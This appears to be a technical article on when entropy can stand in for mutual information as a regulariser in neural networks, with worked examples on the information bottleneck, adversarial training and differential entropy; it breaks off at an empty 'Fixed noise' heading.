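# Entropy as a substitute for mutual information in regularising neural representations

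## What do entropy and mutual information measure in a neural network?

A neural network that classifies images turns each image into a series of intermediate lists of numbers, called hidden representations. Many training methods aim to control how much information about the image a representation carries. Some aim to reduce it, so that the network ignores irrelevant detail or reveals less about the person in a photograph, and others to increase it, so that the network keeps what it needs. The standard measure of this information is mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. It is hard to compute for real networks, so many methods optimise an entropy instead. An entropy is one term in the formula for mutual information, but a network has several entropies, and they do not all change in the same direction.

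X is the input, Z is the hidden representation and Y is the true label. The last layer of a classifier, the softmax, converts scores into class probabilities that sum to one. The hard label Ŷ is the most probable class, and the sampled label Ỹ is a class drawn at random according to these probabilities. Users normally see only the hard label, but the entropy of a softmax output is the entropy of Ỹ, not of Ŷ.

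### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. For a discrete variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the definition is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

measured in bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.) The term log₂ (1/p(x)) is large for rare outcomes, and entropy averages it over all outcomes. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates the definition with a race between eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. A code that gives the favourite a name one bit long and the outsiders names six bits long needs 2 bits per race on average, and the entropy is also 2 bits. Eight equally matched horses would need 3. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain, and it reaches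 its maximum when all outcomes are equally likely.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Z), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Z is in view. To compute it, one takes the entropy of X separately among the cases that share each value of Z, then averages those entropies in proportion to how often each value occurs. Mutual information is the drop from the first quantity to the second, and there are two ways to write it:

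I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X).

The first form, H(X) − H(X|Z), is the uncertainty about the image minus the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. The second, H(Z) − H(Z|X), is the variety of the representations minus the variety that remains for a fixed image, which can only come from noise the network adds. The two are equal because the joint entropy of X and Z can be written as either H(X) + H(Z|X) or H(Z) + H(X|Z). *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023) adds the condition that the individual entropies must be finite. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent.

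For example, a tiny network might receive four equally likely images, a, b, c and d, where a and b show cats and c and d show dogs. It maps a and b to code 0, and c and d to code 1. The four equally likely inputs give H(X) = 2 bits, and the two equally likely codes give H(Z) = 1 bit. Each code leaves two equally likely images, so H(X|Z) = 1 bit. Each image determines its code, so H(Z|X) = 0. The mutual information is therefore H(X) − H(X|Z) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit, or equivalently H(Z) − H(Z|X) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

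Jeon and Van Roy (2024) remark in passing in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* that if one variable fully determines another, their mutual information equals the entropy of either one. This holds for one-to-one maps but not for a network that merges inputs. In the example above, X determines Z, but their mutual information equals H(Z), which is only half of H(X).

Real activations are decimal numbers and not codes. For a continuous variable with density p(z), the sum becomes an integral,

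h(Z) = ∫ p(z) log₂ (1/p(z)) dz,

and the result is differential entropy. Despite the likeness of the formulas it behaves quite differently, as Jeon and Van Roy stress. A variable spread evenly between 0 and 1/2 has a differential entropy of −1 bit. Doubling a variable adds 1 bit to its differential entropy, although nobody has learnt anything from the change of scale; in a layer of 512 units, doubling every activation adds 512 bits. Mutual information is immune to this, because the same constant enters h(Z) and h(Z|X) and cancels when one subtracts them. A difference of differential entropies is therefore still a proper measure of information, provided that both are finite. A single differential entropy is not.

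### From input to representation to prediction

The parts of a classifier form a chain. The representation depends on the image, and the prediction depends on the image only through the representation. Information theorists write this as X → Z → Ỹ, and for every such chain the data processing inequality holds:

I(X;Z) ≥ I(X;Ỹ).

The proof that Bédard gives is short. One expands the information that Z and Ỹ jointly carry about X in two orders:

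I(X;Z,Ỹ) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Ỹ|Z) = I(X;Ỹ) + I(X;Z|Ỹ).

The term I(X;Ỹ|Z) is zero because the prediction depends on the image only through Z. I(X;Z|Ỹ) cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

Suppose the tiny network assigns probability 0.9 to "cat" when the code is 0 and 0.9 to "dog" when the code is 1. Over all four images, the sampled label is "cat" half the time, so H(Ỹ) = 1 bit. For any one image, the 90–10 split leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label. The sampled label therefore carries 0.53 bits about the image, while the code carries 1 bit. The hard label, which is "cat" for code 0 and "dog" for code 1, also carries the full bit here. In a larger network, even the hard label usually loses a lot of information, and a measurement at the output can miss what an earlier layer holds.

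The inequality also applies to a layer's information about the label, so I(Y;Z) can never exceed I(Y;X). Deeper layers therefore have no more Shannon information about the label than the raw pixels do. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) counts this among the results that clash with intuition in machine learning, where people tend to think of deeper layers as more informative. Deeper layers arrange the information so that a simple final layer can use it, but mutual information does not measure that arrangement.

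### The information bottleneck

A classifier learns by lowering a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which averages log (1/p) over the training images, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Low training loss does not guarantee good predictions on new images, because a large network can memorise its training set. A regulariser is an extra term in the loss that discourages memorisation, and a coefficient λ sets its strength. A common example is a penalty on large network weights.

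The information bottleneck uses mutual information as the penalty. Vera, Rey Vega and Piantanida (2021), in *The Role of Mutual Information in Variational Classifiers*, trace the idea to work by Tishby and colleagues in 1999 and write the objective as

minimise H(Y|Z) + λ I(X;Z).

The first term is small when the representation leaves little uncertainty about the label. The second grows with all the information the representation carries about the image, whether or not it is relevant to the label. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, express the same aim as maximising I(Z;Y) − β⁻¹ I(X;Z). Since I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), and the dataset fixes H(Y), the two versions have the same solutions when λ = β⁻¹.

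Three possible codes for the four images illustrate the trade-off. A separate code for each image determines the label and carries 2 bits about the input, so the objective is 0 + 2λ. The two-code network also determines the label but carries only 1 bit, so its objective is λ. A constant code carries no information and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, so its objective is 1. For any λ between 0 and 1, the two-code network has the lowest objective of the three, and it distinguishes cats from dogs but not one cat from another. Above λ = 1, the penalty is large enough that the constant code has the lowest objective, which makes the classifier useless.

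Vera and colleagues give a reason why this penalty might help with new images. They prove, for networks with randomised representations and under some technical assumptions, an upper bound on the gap between training loss and true loss. The bound's main term grows with the square root of I(X;Z) and shrinks as log(n)/√n, where n is the number of training examples. They concede that the bound may not be the tightest available, and rely partly on experiments with small image datasets, in which mutual information and the gap moved together. Penalising I(X;Z) may improve a network, but they find too little evidence for the further claim that ordinary networks generalise well because they compress their inputs even without a penalty.

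### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Besides memorisation, a limit on information might prevent errors on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which a perturbation δ of an image x succeeds if the network's most probable class for x + δ is wrong and δ stays within a fixed limit ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, usually no pixel value may change by more than 8/255 of its range, which people often cannot see. X′ denotes the perturbed input and Z′ its representation.

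Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no successful perturbation exists. Salvatore and colleagues examined one standard network that classified 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. Nobody can try every perturbation, so in practice researchers measure the share of images on which a set of strong attacks fails, and a better attack may still lower that figure. Making networks robust to such perturbations has been an open problem for more than ten years, and Salvatore and colleagues judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

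Adversarial training attempts a cure by training on the perturbed images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work follows, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss. Training alternates between the two problems. First the weights stay fixed while the method searches for a perturbation that makes the loss as high as possible. Then the perturbed images stay fixed while the method adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. The next batch of images meets a changed network, so the search has to start afresh.

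Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the usual search. It begins at a random point within the permitted limit around x and computes how the loss changes with each pixel. It then moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed beyond the limit:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y) ),

where Π is the pulling back, or projection. The method repeats this a fixed number of times. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* describes PGD as the most widely used approach to the inner problem, and although that paper dates from 2024, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark attack.

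Repeating the step matters because when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on perturbations from a single large step, at the larger limits, the networks adapted to that narrow set of perturbations and showed no robustness to PGD. With seven smaller steps per image, their CIFAR-10 network reached 45.8% accuracy under a twenty-step attack. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Later methods have improved on these 2017 results, but designers of such methods still try to reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

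This procedure is connected to information only through a hypothesis about why networks are fragile. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, argues that a representation which retains more information about its training data than the task requires is vulnerable to adversarial examples, because an attacker can exploit the excess. In one of his tests, an attack that succeeded every time against an ordinary network succeeded 35.8% of the time against a network with his version of the bottleneck. One of two networks with an older version did equally well, so the result supports bottlenecks in general more than his version. There are also other possible explanations, because a bottleneck changes more than the amount of information in one layer.

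### Why an entropy is tempting

Penalising I(X;Z) during training requires computing it, or at least its gradient, repeatedly. By definition, I(X;Z) depends on the probability of every combination of image and representation. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Even if we only sorted each number into "dark" or "bright" and counted how often each combination occurred, the table for the images alone would have 2³⁰⁷² cells, a number with 925 digits, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images to fill it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so its table would be far larger.

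Raw pixel counts overstate the difficulty, because photographs are a small part of the space of possible images. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class have a dimension of about 20, though their method tends to underestimate. Dividing each of 20 dimensions into ten intervals still gives 10²⁰ cells, and no one has a formula for where those dimensions lie in pixel space.

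Researchers work around the counting problem in several ways, all of which have drawbacks. Westphal and colleagues sort activations into coarse bins because more refined estimators would be too slow to run throughout training and numerically unstable in high dimensions. They acknowledge that even moderate coarseness can introduce substantial error. Another option is to use neural estimators, which train a second network to estimate the mutual information from samples. Vera and colleagues describe a third method, which replaces I(X;Z) with an upper bound, the average divergence between the distribution of Z for a single image and a fixed reference distribution, often a normal one. This bound is easy to compute, but it assumes that the network adds a known kind of noise to its representation.

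An entropy looks simpler than any of these. Mutual information is a difference of two entropies, and if one of the two stays constant while the network trains, the other carries all of the change. Some entropies are also very cheap. A ten-class network produces its ten probabilities in any case, and their entropy is a sum of ten terms. Training methods have used five different entropies in this role:

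- H(Z), the entropy of the representation, measures how varied the representations are across the whole dataset.
- H(Z|Y), the entropy of the representation given the class, measures how varied they are among inputs with the same label.
- H(X|Z), the entropy of the input given the representation, measures how much doubt about the input remains for someone who sees the representation.
- The marginal label entropy measures how evenly the predicted classes spread over the dataset.
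- The per-example softmax entropy measures how undecided the class probabilities are for a single input; its average over inputs is H(Ỹ|X).

For the four images and two codes, with the 90–10 probabilities from before, these are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0.47 bits respectively, and I(X;Z) is 1 bit. If each image instead has its own code and the class probabilities stay the same, I(X;Z) and H(Z) both rise from 1 bit to 2, H(Z|Y) rises from 0 to 1, and H(X|Z) falls from 1 to 0. The two label entropies don't change. Penalising H(X|Z) to limit I(X;Z) would therefore push I(X;Z) up in this network, and a penalty on either label entropy would be the same for both versions of the network.

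## When does an entropy equal the mutual information up to a constant?

Let A and B be the two entropies whose difference is the mutual information, I = A − B, and suppose that B has the same value c for every setting of the network's weights. Then

loss + λI = loss + λA − λc,

and since λc is the same for every network, penalising A gives the same optimum as penalising I, and the same gradient at every step. The constant need not be zero, and nobody has to know its value.

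Even if A rises whenever I rises, penalising A may not be equivalent to penalising I. The square of I ranks all networks in the same order as I, but the two penalties lead to different networks once a loss is added. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) use this difference in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*. When they penalised I(X;Z) on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, increasing the coefficient made the solutions jump from keeping all the label information to keeping none. Penalising I(X;Z)² also gave solutions that kept some of it.

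A term stays constant in this way in four common situations.

### A discrete representation without noise

A network without noise gives each image exactly one representation, so H(Z|X) is zero. If Z is also discrete,

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X) = H(Z).

H(Z) equals I(X;Z) in the two-code network from the previous section, but H(Z) is larger when a network chooses its codes partly at random. For example, a network might toss a coin to choose between two codes for cats, and between two other codes for dogs. Its H(Z) is 2 bits, but I(X;Z) is 1 bit because the other bit comes from the coin.

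Binning continuous activations also makes them discrete. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in a network without noise the information in the binned activations is exactly their entropy, H(bin(Z)). This equality does not extend to the activations themselves, whose information can be constant, or even infinite, while the binned entropy rises and falls.

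### A fixed input distribution

The second identity starts from the other way of writing the mutual information,

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z).

The dataset determines H(X), so *Mutual Information Gradient Estimation for Representation Learning* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) leaves it out of the gradient. The mutual information subtracts the remaining entropy, H(X|Z), so a method meant to reduce information must raise H(X|Z), as some privacy methods do. With four equally likely images, H(X|Z) and I(X;Z) add up to 2 bits, whether or not the network is noisy.

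The identity requires X to be data. Some methods control the information between two layers of the same network, so the earlier layer takes the place of X, and its entropy changes with the weights. The gradient that Wen and colleagues derive for this case contains the entropies of both layers and their joint entropy. The identity still holds when training images are randomly cropped and flipped, provided that the distribution of crops and flips does not depend on the weights.

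### Noise with a fixed distribution

In a noisy network H(Z|X) is not zero, but it can still be constant. Let Z = f(X) + N, where f is the noiseless part of the network and N is noise that does not depend on the image. For any single image x, Z is just the noise shifted by f(x), and a shift does not change differential entropy. Therefore h(Z|X) = h(N), and

I(X;Z) = h(Z) − h(N).

For normal noise with standard deviation σ in each of d units, h(N) is (d/2) log₂(2πeσ²).

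Suppose a single unit outputs 0 for cats and 1 for dogs, plus noise spread evenly between 0 and 1/2. The noise has a differential entropy of −1 bit. Z then spreads evenly over two intervals with a total length of 1, so h(Z) = 0 and the information is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit. If training moves the output for dogs from 1 to 1/4, the intervals overlap, and half of all outputs fall where they give no information about the class. Both h(Z) and the information drop by 0.5 bits, to −0.5 and 0.5.

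The entropy h(Z) no longer matches the information up to a constant if training can also change the noise. With outputs of 0 and 1, widening the noise from 1/2 to 1 raises h(Z) from 0 to 1 bit and h(N) from −1 to 0, so the information stays at 1 bit. At width 2, h(Z) rises to 1.5 bits while the information falls to 0.5. A penalty on h(Z) would discourage the extra noise even though that noise removes information. Learnt noise is a standard design. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the variational information bottleneck, in which the network computes both the mean and the covariance of Z for each image.

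Even with fixed noise, the identity can fail in deeper layers. Goldfeld and colleagues add Gaussian noise of equal strength to every hidden layer. From the second layer on, noise from earlier layers makes the activations for a single image vary before the layer adds its own noise, and the weights stretch or squeeze this variation. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore have to estimate h(Z|X = x) separately for each image.

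Using the identity also requires computing h(Z). *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) studies how to estimate the entropy of an unknown variable plus known normal noise. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of units. For a network with at most ten units in a hidden layer, Goldfeld and colleagues needed 4 billion samples to guarantee an error near 0.8 nats in the worst case, but they used 4 million after checking that more did not change the results. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely reduced accuracy on MNIST, where their network made 51 errors compared with 50 without noise, but errors rose to 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5.

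### Fixed label frequencies

The last identity concerns information about the label, which most methods want to increase:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

The dataset fixes H(Y), so lowering H(Y|Z) raises I(Y;Z) by the same amount. Nobody knows the true probability of each label given Z, but the classifier supplies its own probabilities q(Y|Z), and Kolchinsky and colleagues split the usual training loss accordingly:

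cross-entropy = H(Y|Z) + D( p(Y|Z) ‖ q(Y|Z) ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is an upper bound on H(Y|Z), and H(Y) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on I(Y;Z).

In the two-code network, the code determines the label, so H(Y|Z) = 0 and I(Y;Z) = 1 bit. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy is 0.15 bits and the lower bound on I(Y;Z) is 0.85 bits. If the last layer then improves and raises that probability to 0.99 while the representation stays the same, the cross-entropy falls to 0.01 bits and the bound rises to 0.99 bits, but I(Y;Z) is still 1 bit.

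*Deep Deterministic Information Bottleneck with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional* (Yu, Yu and Príncipe, 2021) replaces maximising I(Y;Z) with minimising H(Y|Z), which is exact because the entropy of the true labels, H(Y), is constant. It then replaces H(Y|Z) with the cross-entropy, which is an upper bound. The first step does not carry over to the network's own predicted classes, because their entropy depends on the weights.

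### The deterministic information bottleneck

Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, replace I(X;Z) by H(Z) deliberately, in a setting where the two are not equal. Their encoder, the map from X to Z, may be random, and they minimise

H(Z) − β I(Y;Z),

where β corresponds to 1/λ in the earlier notation. They argue that the two quantities measure different costs. I(X;Z) is the amount of information that passes from X to Z, whereas H(Z) is the average number of bits it takes to store Z, including any bits that are only noise. For clustering data or modelling memory, they consider storage the more relevant cost.

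The ordinary bottleneck minimises I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z), which is lower than the entropy objective, H(Z) − β I(Y;Z), by H(Z|X). Noise in the encoder can therefore improve the ordinary objective by raising H(Z|X), but the entropy objective does not subtract this term. Suppose one encoder sends every input to the same code, and another picks one of 256 codes uniformly at random, whatever the input. Neither code carries any information about X, so the ordinary objective is the same for both, but H(Z) is 0 bits for the first and 8 bits for the second.

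To find the best encoder, Strouse and Schwab define a family of objectives,

H(Z) − α H(Z|X) − β I(Y;Z),

with the ordinary bottleneck at α = 1 and their own at α = 0. For α above 0, the solution assigns input x to code z with a probability proportional to

exp[ ( log q(z) − β D( p(Y|x) ‖ q(Y|z) ) ) / α ],

where q(z) is the share of inputs that already use the code. The first term favours popular codes, and the second penalises codes whose inputs have different label probabilities from x. Dividing by a small α magnifies any difference between codes. If two codes differ by 0.5 in the inner bracket, the input splits 62–38 between them at α = 1 and 99.3–0.7 at α = 0.1. In the limit each input goes to a single code, so the encoder is deterministic.

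Strouse and Schwab did not set out to get a deterministic encoder. They concede that the limit of the solutions might not solve the limiting problem, although they would find that surprising. A separate argument shows that some deterministic encoder is optimal. H(Z) is concave in the encoder's probabilities and I(Y;Z) is convex, so the objective H(Z) − β I(Y;Z) is concave. A concave function on a finite table of probabilities reaches its minimum at a corner, where every probability is 0 or 1. The argument does not guarantee that their algorithm finds the best corner.

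They compared the two bottlenecks on random synthetic distributions with 256 inputs and 32 labels, and did not test real data. The two sets of solutions scored about equally well on the ordinary objective, but the ordinary solutions scored much worse on the entropy objective. At small β, where compression matters most, some ordinary solutions had an H(Z) above H(X), so storing the compressed version took more bits than storing the original. Starting the ordinary algorithm near a single-code solution narrowed the gap but did not close it. The deterministic version also converged two to five times faster.

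In ordinary classification the substitution often matters less, because each image has only one correct label. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that for any λ between 0 and 1,

I(Y;Z) − λ I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − λ) I(Y;Z) ≤ (1 − λ) H(Y),

and the same limit holds with H(Z) in place of I(X;Z). A representation that simply copies the label reaches the limit in both, so the two bottlenecks share a solution. The ordinary one has further solutions, such as the network that tosses a coin between two codes for each class.

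They also differ on partial compression. With two equally common classes, a representation that gives the label half the time and a blank otherwise carries 0.5 bits about the image, all of it about the label. No representation with 0.5 bits about the image can carry more about the label, but this one has an H(Z) of 1.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for a representation that always gives the label. In this case, the deterministic bottleneck keeps either the whole label or nothing.

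This assumes discrete codes. Strouse and Schwab warn that for continuous Z the entropy can fall without limit, and that the best encoder then sends every input to the same value, whatever β is. The method of Yu and colleagues has a similar name but avoids this problem because it penalises an estimate of mutual information instead of H(Z).

### Adversarial inputs

In adversarial training the perturbed images X′ depend on the current weights. The fixed-input identity becomes

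I(X′;Z′) = H(X′) − H(X′|Z′),

and H(X′) may now change during training. To find out how far it can move from H(X), one writes the joint entropy of X and X′ in two ways:

H(X) + H(X′|X) = H(X′) + H(X|X′),

and therefore

H(X′) − H(X) = H(X′|X) − H(X|X′).

H(X′|X) measures the randomness of the attack, or how much the perturbed image varies for a given original. H(X|X′) is the uncertainty about the original once the perturbed image is known, and it is positive when the attack turns different images into the same one. If the images are discrete and the attack is deterministic and one-to-one, both terms are zero and H(X′) = H(X).

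For the four equally likely images, H(X) is 2 bits. An attack that turns b and c into the same ambiguous picture leaves three possible outcomes with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so H(X′) drops to 1.5 bits. An attack that starts from a random point and turns each image into one of two perturbed versions, with all eight versions different, raises H(X′) to 3 bits.

Merging is probably rare in practice. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, two images can become identical only if they differ by at most 16/255 in every value, and different photographs are usually much further apart. Random starts can have a far larger effect. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, if all are different, have an entropy of 15.6 bits. If pixels take whole brightness levels, the random start of PGD gives each of the 3,072 values up to 17 levels, for a total of at most 12,557 bits of randomness. The attack then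 removes some of this randomness by pushing many pixels to the edge of their range. The amount removed depends on the gradients, and therefore on the weights.

For continuous inputs, even a deterministic one-to-one attack can change the entropy. If a pixel value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the attack moves every value 10% closer to the midpoint, no value moves by more than 0.05 and no two values merge. The differential entropy still falls by 0.15 bits, because the range shrinks.

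A change in H(X′|Z′) may therefore reflect the attack rather than the representation. For the two-code network, H(X′|Z′) is 1 bit under a deterministic one-to-one attack that changes no codes, and 2 bits under the attack with two versions of each image. I(X′;Z′) is 1 bit in both cases, so the increase in H(X′|Z′) removed no information.

The identity holds within a single training step. Mądry and colleagues' procedure keeps the perturbed images fixed while it adjusts the weights, so H(X′) is constant for that update, and raising H(X′|Z′) has the same gradient as lowering I(X′;Z′). The constant changes when the attack runs again, so values of H(X′|Z′) from different epochs or networks are not comparable as measures of information. The identity fails even within a step if the method differentiates through the attack.

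One way round this is to refer to the original image:

I(X;Z′) = H(X) − H(X|Z′).

The dataset fixes H(X) regardless of the attack. However, I(X;Z′) excludes any information Z′ carries about the perturbation alone, so it measures something different.

The other three identities do not involve H(X′). H(Z′) still equals I(X′;Z′) in a discrete network without noise, and fixed additive noise still contributes a constant. The attack changes the image but not its true label, so H(Y) also stays fixed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* when they analyse adversarial training through I(Y;Z′). *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information* (2024) instead penalises the mutual information between the perturbation and the network's output. The entropies of the perturbation and the output both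 depend on the weights, so neither entropy can replace that mutual information on its own.

### Equality, bound and correlation

Many surrogates only bound the mutual information, rather than equalling it up to a constant. Minimising an upper bound is safe in the sense that if the bound ends at 0.3 bits, the information is at most 0.3 bits. Maximising a lower bound similarly guarantees that the information is at least the bound's final value. Minimising a lower bound or maximising an upper bound gives no such guarantee, because training can widen the gap between the bound and the information without changing the information.

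H(Z) is an upper bound on I(X;Z) for any discrete representation, since H(Z|X) cannot be negative, so minimising H(Z) is a safe way to compress the representation. Maximising H(Z) may not preserve more information, because an encoder that picks one of 256 codes uniformly at random reaches the maximum of 8 bits while carrying no information about X.

Minimising a lower bound fails in the same way. H(Y) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on I(Y;Z), and hence on I(X;Z). Suppose we minimise it to remove information about the input from a representation, in a network with a separate code for each of the four images. If the last layer gives 50–50 probabilities for every image, the cross-entropy is 1 bit and the bound is 0, but Z still carries 2 bits about X.

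The variational information bottleneck uses bounds in the safe direction for both of its terms. It lowers the cross-entropy, and its penalty is the upper bound that Vera and colleagues describe, an average divergence from a fixed reference distribution r. This average equals

I(X;Z) + D( p(Z) ‖ r ),

so minimising it also pulls the overall distribution of Z towards r. As *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* explains, if the units are independent under r, the penalty also discourages dependence between the units of Z. The original bottleneck has no such aim.

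A safe bound can also make a network worse. In Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a standard network had 7.36% error, the same network with the variational penalty had 9.31%, and their own method had 5.66%. They report only one coefficient for the variational penalty, 0.01, and a different setting might have done better. The comparison therefore does not show that the looseness of the bound caused the higher error.

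*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) notes that upper bounds on two entropies give neither an upper nor a lower bound on their difference. For example, if the true entropies are 2 bits and 1 bit, their difference, the mutual information, is 1 bit. Upper bounds of 2.5 and 1.1 bits would give 1.4 bits, while upper bounds of 2.1 and 1.9 bits would give 0.2. This problem disappears if the second entropy is constant, as in the four identities. For instance, subtracting the known entropy of the noise from an upper bound on h(Z) gives an upper bound on I(X;Z).

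Published derivations do not always keep these relations apart. Zhang and colleagues write ΔZ for the change that an attack causes in the representation, and claim that

I(Y;Z′) ≈ I(Y;Z) + I(Y;ΔZ|Z).

By the chain rule, the right-hand side equals the information that Z and ΔZ jointly carry about the label. Since Z′ is their sum, the right-hand side is an upper bound on I(Y;Z′), and it can be loose. If Z is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs and the attack shifts each representation to 0, the right-hand side is 1 bit and the left-hand side is 0. Later they flag an image as attacked if a divergence is high, and they present that divergence as an upper bound on an information term. The information can be low even when its upper bound is high, so the evidence for their detector is its measured accuracy rather than this derivation.

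Goldfeld and colleagues found that in small noisy networks, H(bin(Z)) rose and fell with their estimate of I(X;Z) during training. This correlation is a weaker relationship than a bound. The two quantities had different values, and Goldfeld and colleagues say that the binned entropy is formally not an estimator of the mutual information. Both quantities fell because the representations of images from the same class moved closer together.

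A test with a single neuron shows how the correlation can fail. Goldfeld and colleagues trained the neuron on four inputs, three of them from one class. With little noise, I(X;Z) dipped twice as the outputs for those three inputs merged. With more noise, the three outputs were indistinguishable from the start, so merging them removed no information, and I(X;Z) only rose as the two classes moved apart. They saw a similar effect in a larger network, where under strong noise the clusters still tightened but the information hardly fell. A penalty on H(bin(Z)) in such a network could tighten the clusters further while removing almost no information.

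## What happens when the network is deterministic and its activations are continuous?

Most trained classifiers add no noise when they process an image, and their activations are continuous. For such a network, I(X;Z) is usually infinite if one treats the images as continuous, and usually constant if one treats them as a finite dataset, so in both cases it provides no gradient for training. The differential entropy h(Z) is often finite and changes with the weights, but some of those changes don't reflect any change in the information Z contains about X.

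### Infinite information

Suppose X is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a layer outputs it unchanged as Z. Each binary digit of Z adds 1 bit of information about X, and Z has infinitely many digits, so I(X;Z) is infinite. The formula h(Z) − h(Z|X) gives the same answer. Here h(Z) is 0. Fixing X fixes Z to a single point, and differential entropy falls without limit as a range shrinks to a point, so h(Z|X) is −∞.

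If a layer kept only the average brightness of a photograph, as an exact number, it would discard almost all of the image, but its mutual information with the photograph would still be infinite. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove that I(X;Z) is infinite in every hidden layer for almost every choice of weights. They assume that at least part of the input distribution has a continuous density. They also assume an activation function whose slope is always positive, such as tanh or the sigmoid, or one that stretches and squeezes distances only within fixed limits, such as the leaky ReLU.

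The theorem does not cover the ordinary ReLU, because this function replaces negative numbers with zero and so can map a whole range of inputs to one value. Amjad and Geiger work through a small ReLU network in which the mutual information is finite for some weights and infinite for others.

Even when two networks have the same mutual information, one may be much more robust. Amjad and Geiger give an example with two-number inputs. In one class, the first number lies between 0 and 1/2 and the second is close to 0. In the other class, the first is close to 0 and the second lies between 1/2 and 1. A network that outputs the sum of the two numbers puts the classes next to each other, so a small perturbation can push an input across the boundary. A network that outputs only the second number leaves a gap of almost 1/2. Both networks score the same on the bottleneck objective, so training on it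 does not favour the robust one.

### A constant on a finite dataset

Digital images take finitely many values, and a training set contains only N of them. If all N are different and equally likely, H(X) is log₂ N, or 15.6 bits for 50,000 images. As long as no two images share a representation, Z identifies the image and I(X;Z) is also 15.6 bits. A small change to the weights moves the representations without merging any, so the information stays the same and its gradient is zero. If two images land on the same point, the information drops by 2/N, or 0.00004 bits, in a single jump. According to Amjad and Geiger, Saxe and colleagues found in experiments that the information stayed at log N throughout training.

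Replacing I(X;Z) with the discrete entropy H(Z) doesn't help. The two are equal in a network without noise, so H(Z) also stays at 15.6 bits.

Some methods still compute a gradient for this case. Wen and colleagues derive one for a deterministic encoder from the entropies of Z and of the pair (X, Z), and estimate both parts from samples. But the pair has no joint density, because each x occurs with only one z, so the second part is undefined. Their estimate is finite only because they smooth the samples with a kernel. They report better representations than competing methods, so the direction they compute may well be useful for training, but it cannot be the gradient of I(X;Z).

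### Differential entropy and scale

If a layer has d units and the network multiplies all its activations by a, then

h(aZ) = h(Z) + d log₂|a|.

If a layer scales its activations Z by a positive factor a, the next layer can divide its weights by a and produce the same predictions. A penalty on h(Z) therefore rewards the network for shrinking its activations, and the reward has no limit because h(Z) falls to −∞ as a approaches zero.

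Fixing the scale of each unit only partly closes this loophole. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, Mikulasch and Zenke (2026) give the general rule that a linear map W changes the differential entropy by ½ log|WWᵀ|, which depends on the angles between the rows of W as well as their lengths. For example, suppose two independent normal units are mixed until their correlation is 0.99, with each unit's standard deviation kept at 1. This lowers h(Z) by 2.8 bits, even though the next layer can still undo the mixing.

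Entropy can be a sensible target if another term in the objective constrains the distribution. Mikulasch and Zenke study self-supervised learning, which trains on unlabelled data by comparing two views of the same item, such as two crops of a photograph. They maximise the entropy of the representations plus their average log-probability under a chosen distribution. If that distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1, scaling up the activations raises their entropy but makes them less probable. For normally distributed activations, the sum is highest when their standard deviation is also 1. Adding the mutual information between the two views' representations did not systematically change performance on image datasets. They argue that maximising entropy already stops the network from merging different inputs. This supports raising entropy to preserve information, but not lowering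 it to remove information.

### Fixed noise

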